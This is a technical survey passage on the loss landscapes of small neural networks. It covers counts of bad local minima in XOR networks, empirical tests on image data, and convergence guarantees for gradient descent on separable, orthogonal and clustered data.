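| 5 | 80 / 81 | 100 / 100 | 68 / 51 | 100 / 27 |
| 6 | 89 / 91 | 100 / 100 | 69 / 61 | 100 / 17 |
| 7 | 89 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 69 | 100 / 58 |

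Wider networks succeed more often, but even networks with seven ReLUs fail in 3% to 31% of runs. Świrszcz and colleagues observe that the stuck networks are almost linear near the data points. They suggest that most points fall in the same linear region of the network, as they do at the best linear fit in the ReLU constructions.

The last column shows why a failure rate doesn't measure the number of local minima. With three sigmoid neurons, gradient descent always succeeded and Adam never did. Both optimizers had the same data and architecture, so the difference must come from how they updated the weights. Świrszcz and colleagues don't count these failures as finite minima, because the sigmoids saturate. They don't state the loss or the number of runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

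Both datasets meet the subspace theorem's data conditions. With a constant coordinate added, each class spans two dimensions and both classes together span three. The bound is therefore eight softplus neurons, the same as for XOR without the constant. The failures are consistent with the theorem because ReLUs and sigmoids do not meet its neuron conditions.

### Counting the minima of XOR networks

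*Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) points out that published results on XOR appear to contradict one another. Some prove that there are no bad local minima, while others list many.

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers prove that their seven-weight network has no bad local minima. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, a three-dimensional set of weights has zero squared error, and every other critical point is a saddle. The errors at the saddles are 0.32, about 0.403 and about 0.407. At an error of 0.32, the network outputs ½ on all four examples. The published version, *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network* (1996), adds that the saddles occupy zero volume and concludes that training with momentum reaches zero error with probability one. That conclusion doesn't follow from zero volume alone, since a set of zero volume can still attract many starting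 points.

Hamey's *XOR has no local minima* reaches the same conclusion by constructing paths along which training could escape from each supposed local minimum. Adding neurons can introduce a suboptimal local minimum. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) cite a later paper in which Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found one in an XOR network with three hidden neurons.

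In "488 Solutions to the XOR Problem", Coetzee and Stonick found many bad minima in a network with only two hidden neurons. They used tanh neurons, targets of ±0.8, and squared loss plus 0.05 times the squared length of the weight vector. They ran four algorithms 250 times each, including two that follow paths of critical points from an easier problem to the real one. Not counting copies made by swapping the hidden neurons or flipping the signs of their weights, they found 17 minima and 44 saddles. Four of the minima classify all four examples correctly, and the other 13 classify only two correctly. Counting up to eight copies of each, there are 488 solutions, of which 136 are minima.

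The penalty creates at least one of these bad minima. At zero weights, the training loss on XOR has no negative curvature, as with softplus neurons, and decreases only through terms above second order. Any penalty on all the weights, however weak, makes every eigenvalue of the Hessian positive and turns this saddle into a local minimum.

Mehta and colleagues confirm this for tanh networks with one to six hidden neurons and a penalized logistic loss. The zero-weight point was a bad minimum at every width and penalty strength they tried. This minimum can be so shallow that a search with a loose tolerance could miss it. With one hidden neuron, they found a saddle next to it whose loss was only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ higher.

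The researchers searched for minima using basin hopping, which repeatedly changes the weights at random, minimizes the loss again and accepts or rejects the result. They then looked for the saddles that connect pairs of minima. To exclude degenerate points, they treated eigenvalues below 10⁻⁹ as zero. The smallest eigenvalue they considered genuine was about ten times that threshold.

At a penalty strength of 10⁻⁶, networks with one or two hidden neurons also had bad minima away from zero. With three or more, every minimum except the one at zero weights fitted the data. Mehta and colleagues report at least one bad minimum at strengths of 0.1 and 0.01, while at 0.001 and below the only bad minimum they report is the one at zero weights. The number of minima grows quickly with width and falls as the penalty gets stronger. With six neurons and a strength of 0.01, their graph shows only two minima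 apart from the zero-weight point. Both assign the correct answer a probability of at least 0.85 on every example, so their training error is zero.

Bad minima can misclassify only a few points. Coetzee and Stonick also trained five tanh neurons on 45 points in two interlocking classes. They found 28 minima, not counting copies. Only two of these classify every point correctly, but 26 of the 28 misclassify at most two points. They also found at least 1,694 saddles, and were still finding more after several weeks of computing.

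In *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, Verpoort, Lee and Wales used similar methods to map the minima of larger networks and the saddles between them. When the network is shallow or the data are plentiful, the minima form a funnel that leads to low losses. Deep networks with little data have more minima, but these have similar losses and low barriers between them. These results help explain why training succeeds, but they do not test the theorems, because minima with similar losses need not have zero training error.

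### Image classifiers and random data

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda*, looked for bad local minima in ReLU networks of a more realistic size. They proved that the bad minimum at the best linear fit also exists in deep ReLU networks, provided every layer is wide enough to represent the linear classifier.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with five starting points. One copied a trained linear classifier, and three others used unusually large or widely spread offsets. The table gives the values after training and the largest further drop in loss that the gradient and smallest eigenvalue allow under the quadratic estimate above.

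| Starting point | Loss | Gradient length | Smallest eigenvalue | Possible further fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.006 | 0.0074 | 0.0007 | 0.04 |
| Copy of a linear classifier | 1.570 | 0.0414 | 0.0156 | 0.05 |
| Offsets raised by 20 | 2.330 | 0.0090 | 0.0005 | 0.08 |
| Offsets between −50 and 50 | 2.315 | 0.0048 | 0.0000 | No limit |
| Offsets between −10 and 10, no momentum | 0.220 | 0.0564 | 0.0013 | 1.2 |

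The second row fits the theory well. The loss hardly changed from its starting value of 1.5702, and every neuron stayed active on every example, so the network was still linear on the training data.

The other rows show only that training got stuck. In the third and fourth, the loss is above log 10 ≈ 2.303, which is the loss the network would have if all its output weights and offsets were zero. Cross-entropy is convex in those parameters, so the loss at a local minimum can't be above log 10. If the reported values are plain cross-entropy, neither point is a local minimum. In the last row, the possible fall is larger than the loss itself, so the test does not show that a minimum with a similar loss is nearby.

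The eigenvalue estimates can also miss small negative eigenvalues. Goldblum and colleagues used 500 steps of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a shifted Hessian until the direction of most negative curvature dominates. For the copied linear classifier, the largest eigenvalue is about 113,600, and the shift must be at least about half of that. Over 500 steps, the vector's component along a direction with curvature −1 then grows less than 1% more than its component along a flat direction, so the method could easily miss it. With the default start, the largest eigenvalue is only 24, so 500 steps are enough to detect such a direction.

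Goldblum and colleagues conclude that bad minima are more common than researchers had believed, and that training avoids them because people have tuned starting weights and optimizers over many years. Their experiments use ReLU networks with ten classes and cross-entropy loss, so the results do not conflict with the theorems for two classes and smooth neurons.

#### The volume of bad regions

Soudry and Hoffer compared how much of weight space belongs to good and bad minima. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, with squared loss and Gaussian inputs. They define the volume of an activation region as the probability that random Gaussian input weights fall in it.

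As the number of examples n grows, the total volume of regions containing differentiable local minima with training error above a fixed level becomes exponentially small compared with the volume of regions containing global minima. This result requires the input dimension to grow faster than √n and the number of weights to exceed n by a factor of about log⁴ n. It only compares the two volumes and does not imply that a random starting point lies in a region containing a global minimum, because the lower bound on the volume of those regions, about e^(−2n log n), is itself exponentially small.

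The experiments used far fewer weights than the theorem requires. Soudry and Hoffer divided the classes of each image dataset into two groups and trained ReLU networks with about one weight per example:

| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 784 | 89 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 16 | 0% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1,280,000 | 12,288 | 105 | 0.1% |

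For 70,000 examples, log⁴ n is about 15,500, so the theorem does not directly explain these results. In networks with one or two hidden layers trained on Gaussian inputs with random labels, the training error also reached zero once there were more weights than examples. These runs show that ordinary training can find good solutions for ReLU networks, even though these networks also have bad minima, such as the point where every neuron is off.

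#### A regression study from 2026

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, April 2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks, but for regression rather than classification. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with 17 neurons. The loss is the squared error averaged over Gaussian inputs, and all output weights are fixed at 1.

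With 17 or 18 student neurons, many of 10,000 simulated runs ended at one of several distinct, non-zero losses. Each level corresponds to a certain number of student neurons pointing away from the teacher's neurons while the others compensate. With 19 student neurons, almost all runs ended near zero loss. At the higher levels, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, but the task has no labels, so these minima provide no evidence about a classifier's training error.

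### A direct test of the subspace theorem

None of these experiments combines softplus neurons with a smooth hinge loss, so none tests the subspace theorem directly. The table lists the conditions for the main classification experiments.

| Experiment | Data conditions met | Loss | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Świrszcz and colleagues, ten points | Neither theorem | Logistic | Sigmoid |
| Świrszcz and colleagues, XOR and flattened XOR | Subspace | Not stated | ReLU or sigmoid |
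| Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers | Subspace | Squared | Sigmoid |
| Yang and colleagues | Subspace | Squared | Sigmoid |
| Coetzee and Stonick, XOR | Subspace | Squared, with penalty | Tanh |
| Coetzee and Stonick, 45 points | Neither theorem | Squared, with penalty | Tanh |
| Mehta and colleagues | Subspace | Logistic, with penalty | Tanh |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Neither theorem (ten classes) | Cross-entropy | ReLU |
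| Soudry and Hoffer, random data | Neither theorem, for n well above 2d | Squared | ReLU |

A direct test would be to repeat the experiment on XOR and flattened XOR with eight softplus neurons, the seventh-power hinge and no penalty. Every run that converges to a local minimum should have zero training error. If a run stops with a misclassified example, the derivative check for switched-off neurons and a longer run in double precision should show that the loss can still be lowered. The eight points in the plane can serve as a control, because they have a known bad local minimum at every width, and the same procedure should recognize it.

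## What the guarantees say about gradient descent

A guarantee about local minima does not show whether gradient descent reaches one or how long that takes. In each example below, every local minimum has zero training error, yet training fails or takes far too long. The examples use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

### Failure without a bad local minimum

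The weights can grow without bound while an example stays misclassified. Suppose a model with a single weight w has output −we^(−w) on a positive example, and the loss is the fourth-power hinge. The loss is zero for w ≤ −0.57, and there are no other local minima. But if gradient flow starts at w = 2, w keeps increasing, and the output rises from −0.27 toward zero without ever becoming positive. The exponential neuron added to dead ReLUs failed in the same way.

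Training can also stop at a critical point that is not a local minimum. Suppose three linear layers share one weight z, so the network outputs z³ on x = 1, and the label is −1. The loss max(0, 1 + z³)⁴ has local minima only at z ≤ −1, where it is zero. Its derivative, 12z²(1 + z³)³, is positive for every z > 0 and zero at z = 0. So from any positive start, z falls toward zero without passing it, and the example stays misclassified.

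Gradient flow from random starting weights has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, a critical point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. For linearly separable data, every critical point with non-zero training error is a strict saddle by Lemma 1, provided the second network g, if there is one, is smooth. So if gradient flow converges on such data, its limit almost surely has zero training error.

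The subspace theorem does not give this. The all-zero weights of a softplus network on XOR, for example, are not a strict saddle. Such points are slow to leave. If the loss near a critical point falls like −x^p/p, gradient flow takes this long to move from x = 0.01 to x = 1:

| p | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 (strict saddle) | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ |

Training can be extremely slow even with no saddle on the way. This happens with one softplus neuron without an offset, f(x) = a·log(1 + e^(wx)), trained on one example, x = 1 with label −1. Every critical point of the fourth-power hinge loss has zero loss in this case. The output has the sign of a, so a must become negative. If training starts at w = 0 with a large positive a, it also lowers w, which makes log(1 + e^w) nearly zero and removes most of the gradient for a. The sign of a changes after about 600 units of time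 when a starts at 4, about 10⁷ when it starts at 6, and about 10²¹ when it starts at 10.

### Logistic loss and the limiting direction

Under the logistic loss, successful training has no end point, because the weights grow without bound. The useful question is which direction they approach.

For example, let f(x) = w·x be a linear classifier, with a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (0, −2). We use the exponential loss e^(−y f(x)) because it gives exact formulas for w and behaves like the logistic loss on examples classified correctly by a wide margin. If w starts at zero, gradient flow on the summed loss gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

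| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.65 | 0.012 |
| 10⁴ | 9.2 | 5.3 | 0.58 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁸ | 18.4 | 9.9 | 0.54 | 0.000000012 |

The ratio approaches ½, where both examples have the same margin. This is the max-margin direction, in which a weight vector of fixed length makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Daniel Soudry and co-authors proved in 2018 that gradient descent on logistic regression converges to the max-margin direction for any linearly separable data. The direction converges slowly, but both examples are classified correctly as soon as training starts.

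For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without offsets, doubling all the weights quadruples every output. The signs of the outputs therefore depend only on the direction of the weights. If that direction converges to one that classifies every training example correctly, the training error is zero from some finite time on.

### Counting updates on separable data

*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) bounds the number of updates that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs to train a leaky ReLU network on linearly separable data. SGD updates the weights after each example. The network has 2k neurons, half with a fixed output weight v and half with −v, and training changes only the input weights. The loss is the ordinary hinge loss. Inputs have length at most 1, and some vector w* satisfies y(w*·x)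 ≥ 1 on every example (x, y).

The proof adapts the one for the perceptron. Let W be the list of all input weight vectors, and let W* contain w* for each neuron with a positive output weight and −w* for each of the others. Training starts from W = 0 with learning rate η.

1. Each update raises the inner product W·W* by at least 2kηvα, because every neuron has slope at least α and moves in a direction that agrees with W*.
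2. Each update raises |W|² by less than 2η + 2kη²v². The term 2η appears because an update happens only when y f(x) < 1.
3. After t updates, W·W* is therefore at least proportional to t, while |W| is at most proportional to √t. Since W·W* cannot exceed |W||W*|, the updates must stop.

With v = 1/√(2k), gradient descent stops after at most (|w*|²/α²)(1 + 2/η) updates, and every example is then classified correctly with the required margin. For |w*| = 10, α = 0.1 and η = 1, the bound is 30,000 updates, regardless of the number of neurons.

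Brutzkus and colleagues tested this on 3,000 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, a subset that is separable although the full training set is not. Training reached a global minimum in all 40 runs at each width of 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, a 2021 paper, extends the approach to separable data with some wrong labels. The trained leaky ReLU network predicts new examples almost as well as the best linear classifier, whatever its width and starting weights.

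For plain ReLUs, the bound fails because α is zero. Brutzkus and colleagues analyze an example in which the chance of successful training depends on the network's width. The d training examples are the standard basis vectors, all labeled +1, and the network has k hidden neurons with output weight +1 and k with output weight −1. Each example affects only its own coordinate of the weights, so training succeeds exactly when every example initially activates at least one neuron with a positive output weight. If the initial weights are random, independent and symmetric, this happens with probability (1 − 2^(−k))^d. For d = 1,000, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁴ at k = 5, 38% at k = 10 and 99.9% at k = 20, although bad local minima exist at all three widths.

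### Changing the algorithm for ReLUs

In *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, Wang, Giannakis and Chen (2019) instead change the update rule so that dead data points still move the weights. The usual update for neuron j contains an indicator that is 1 if wⱼ·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. They add Gaussian noise to wⱼ·x inside this indicator, but only for neurons whose output weight has the same sign as the example's label. When one of these neurons is inactive, the noise sometimes makes it count as active, and the update then turns it toward the example.

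The restriction on signs keeps the perceptron argument valid. In step 2, the sum of yaⱼ(wⱼ·x) over the neurons counted as active must stay below 1. If yaⱼ is positive, wrongly including an inactive neuron adds a negative term and wrongly leaving out an active one removes a positive term, so both mistakes make the sum smaller. If yaⱼ is negative, the same mistakes would make it larger.

The result holds for linearly separable data and any fixed output weights that include both signs, so two neurons are enough. If k neurons have output weights of ±1/√k and training starts from zero, the number of updates is at most k²|w*|²(1 + 2/η). This is the leaky ReLU bound with k² in place of 1/α². For 100 neurons and the earlier values of |w*| and η, the bound is three million updates.

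The bad local minima remain, but the modified updates do not stop at them. Because these updates are no longer gradients of the loss, the theorem does not explain why ordinary gradient descent often succeeds with ReLUs.

### Orthogonally separable and nearly orthogonal data

Analyses of ordinary gradient flow in ReLU networks have needed stronger conditions on the data. *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* (Phuong and Lampert, 2021) assumes that two examples have a positive inner product if their labels agree, and a zero or negative one if they differ. Such data are linearly separable, but not all linearly separable data meet this condition. For example, positive examples at (3, 1) and (−1, 1) violate it because their inner product is −2, even if the horizontal axis separates them from all the negative examples.

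The network has any number p of ReLUs, and gradient flow trains both layers on the logistic loss. The starting weights are tiny and balanced, meaning that |aⱼ| = |wⱼ| for each neuron. Training then has two phases:

- While the weights are still tiny, each neuron either switches off on all examples or turns toward one class. It then stays active on that class and contributes nothing on the other.
- The neurons for each class then act as a linear network trained on that class alone, so their directions converge to the class's own max-margin direction.

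The squared length of the weights grows like log t. In an experiment with 100 neurons and 20 input coordinates, the trained weight matrix had only two singular values not close to zero, as the theorem predicts.

Phuong and Lampert state that this holds with probability at least 1 − 1/2^p for a network with p neurons. But that is a bound on the probability that at least one neuron stays active, and the network needs one for each class. A neuron qualifies for the positive class if its output weight is positive and it starts out active on a chosen positive example. With random signs, this has probability ¼, and the same holds for the negative class. Both classes therefore get a neuron with probability at least 1 − 2(¾)^p, which is 89% for 10 neurons and 99.4% for 20.

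Their theorem also assumes that the support examples of each class, those closest to its margin, span the input space. This makes r+ = r− = r, so Δr is zero and the subspace theorem never applies to these data. Raw images are usually not orthogonally separable either, because pixel values are never negative and two images that share a lit pixel have a positive inner product.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) extends the analysis to more than two classes and cross-entropy loss, for networks with at least one neuron per class. Under further conditions on the data and the starting weights, the direction of the weights converges. In the limit, the hidden-layer outputs of each class lie on a single line, and the lines of different classes are perpendicular. Min and colleagues report that simple real data approximately satisfy orthogonal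 separability.

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) gives a guarantee for nearly orthogonal inputs with any labels. It covers squared loss, but with labels of ±1, zero loss also means zero training error. For n inputs of length 1, the matrix of inner products must differ from the identity by less than 1/√n in operator norm. Each ReLU's output weight aⱼ and input weights wⱼ must start with |aⱼ| ≥ |wⱼ|, which PyTorch's default initialization rarely satisfies. With at least 4 log(n/ε) ReLUs, gradient flow then drives the loss to zero with probability at least 1 − ε, at an exponential rate of order 1/n or faster.

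The proof works by ruling out dead data points:

1. With enough neurons, every example probably starts with an active neuron whose output weight has the sign of its label.
2. Gradient flow keeps aⱼ² − |wⱼ|² constant, so output weights never change sign, and at least one such neuron stays active on each example.
3. While every example has an active neuron, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, so the loss falls exponentially.

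*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) uses a similar invariant for gradient descent with finite steps.

For n = 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, 47 neurons are enough, but random inputs must have a dimension of order n², or about a million. Inputs this close to orthogonal are linearly independent, so the separable theorem already rules out bad local minima for a network with a single softplus neuron. Dana and colleagues also prove a convergence rate, and they do so for ReLU networks, whose loss does have bad local minima.

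### Clusters and XOR

Separability and exact subspaces are unnecessary if the data form tight clusters. *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2020) uses a smoothed ReLU, which is quadratic on a short interval above zero, and fixes the output weights at ±1.

The general theorem has no condition on the network's width or the data's geometry. If the logistic loss starts below 1/n^(1+C), for a certain constant C, gradient descent with suitable step sizes drives it to zero at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps. When C is large enough, a loss this low already implies that every training example is classified correctly, so the theorem does not cover how training reaches that point.

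A second theorem shows that gradient descent reaches a loss small enough for the general theorem when the data form four clusters of similar size, two per class. All inputs have length 1, the clusters are small, and the centers of clusters with different labels have an inner product below a small constant. These conditions allow the XOR arrangement. If the width exceeds a certain power of log(nd/δ), then with probability 1 − δ a single step from random weights reaches that loss, so the training error is zero after one step.

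Chatterji and colleagues could not approximate the network by its linearization at the starting weights, as is common, because that approximation fails as the weights go to infinity. Earlier results that relied on it needed wider networks to guarantee smaller losses.

*Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) considers XOR clusters in which a small constant fraction of the labels may be wrong. The positive clusters have centers ±μ₁ and the negative ones ±μ₂, for perpendicular unit vectors μ₁ and μ₂. The ReLU network has fixed output weights, and its width can be constant for a given failure probability. The number of examples and the dimension d need only be logarithmically large, and the variance within clusters is at most a small multiple of 1/d in each direction.

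At the start, a typical neuron has a correlation of about 1/√d with some cluster center. One large gradient step raises this to a constant. After 1 + 1/(4η) steps, where the learning rate η lies in a fixed range, the network's predictions match the labels on all the correctly labeled training examples and none of the wrongly labeled ones. The training error therefore equals the fraction of wrong labels. This would be a failure by the standard of a theorem about local minima, but the network's test error is close to the best possible.

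| Result | Neurons | Steps | Data | Linearly separable | Different subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brutzkus and colleagues | Leaky ReLU, any even number | At most (\|w*\|²/α²)(1 + 2/η) updates | Separable with a margin | Yes | Not needed |
| Wang and colleagues | ReLU, two or more | At most k²\|w*\|²(1 + 2/η) updates | Separable with a margin | Yes | Not needed |
| Phuong and Lampert | ReLU, any number | Direction converges as t → ∞ | Orthogonally separable | Yes | No |
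| Dana and colleagues | ReLU, 4 log(n/ε) | Exponential rate of order 1/n | Nearly orthogonal | Yes | Yes |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Smoothed ReLU, power of log(nd/δ) | One step, then loss falls as 1/t | Four tight clusters | Not needed | Not needed |
| Frei and colleagues | ReLU, constant number | Constant number | XOR clusters, some wrong labels | Not needed | Not needed |

Small noise in every direction can reduce Δr to zero, because the subspace condition depends on exact ranks. The cluster conditions depend on distances and angles, so the same noise leaves clusters tight and nearly orthogonal inputs nearly orthogonal. But none of the cluster results covers two classes spread evenly over two perpendicular planes, a case the subspace theorem does cover.

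Most of the proofs also fix the output weights. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a network with two ReLUs learns a linear function from a finite sample despite many saddle points, but this result is for regression rather than classification.

### A benign landscape with a hard target

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (September 2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that training can be hard in the worst case even when the loss landscape is benign. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node takes vectors from its children and returns a vector that is linear in each of them separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If the tree is a chain, the model is a deep linear network.

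Branching lets the model compute logical functions. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, a node with eight entries can compute XOR. A tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of n bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd.

Furman and colleagues assume that the loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs and that the model can represent the target exactly. Under these assumptions, they prove that every local minimum is global if its weights have minimum norm, meaning that no smaller weights give the same function. For a product aw, this means |a| = |w|, as in Phuong and Lampert's balanced start. If the weights start at minimum norm, gradient flow keeps them at minimum norm. Even without this condition, every non-optimal point has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the main theorems with the proof assistant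 Lean.

But gradient descent cannot learn every such target in polynomially many steps. For example, the label may be the parity of an unknown subset of the n bits. Michael Kearns proved that no method can learn all such parity functions from polynomially many approximate averages over the data, and the gradient of an expected loss is such an average. The same limit applies to ReLU networks.

The two results are compatible because the landscape theorem describes where descent can end, and the hardness theorem describes how long it takes. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles account for the delay. They examine the saddle at which every entry of every node is ½, so the network ignores its input. Moving a small distance ρ from this saddle lowers the loss by at most a constant times ρ^(n/2+1). For n = 64 bits, the exponent is 33. In the one-dimensional model from the start of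 this section, setting p = 33 and starting at distance 0.1 gives an escape time of about 3 × 10²⁹.

Furman and colleagues do not prove that training passes near this saddle, and they only conjecture the general link between hard targets and flat saddles. The hardness also concerns learning parity on all 2ⁿ inputs, so a wide network may still fit a small training set with parity labels without learning parity itself.

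A similar conclusion holds for training error. Wang and colleagues cite an older result that training a network with only three nodes is NP-complete. Adding Liang and colleagues' exponential neuron to such a network gives a new loss, and every local minimum of that loss classifies the data correctly. An algorithm that could always find a local minimum of this loss in polynomial time whenever one exists would solve an NP-complete problem. So unless P = NP, removing the bad local minima cannot make training fast in every case.

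### Useful explanation or wrong object

Brutzkus and colleagues criticize Nguyen and Hein's work for analyzing only the landscape, "without direct implications on performance of optimization methods". Furman and colleagues object more broadly that, since some targets are hard, "any explanation which works for arbitrary targets is insufficient" to account for the success of training. Bad local minima also need not matter, since training with 40 ReLUs almost always avoids them in the basis-vector example.

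The objection about arbitrary targets is strongest against guarantees for wide layers and added neurons, which hold for nearly any labels. It is weaker against the theorems for separable classes and different subspaces, because these depend on a property of the data. For example, the subspace theorem covers two-bit parity (XOR) but not parity on three or more bits, where each class spans the whole space.

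Landscape theorems are useful because their proofs can contain the start of a convergence proof. Brutzkus and colleagues first prove that every critical point of their loss is a global minimum by taking the inner product of the gradient with W*. Step 1 of their update count uses the same inner product, which measures progress because W* stays fixed throughout training.

The proof for different subspaces gives no such measure. Its directions uⱼ depend on the current weights, and the proof needs second-order terms to show that the loss can fall. To get a bound on training time from it, we would have to show that gradient descent finds these directions and determine how quickly the loss falls along them.
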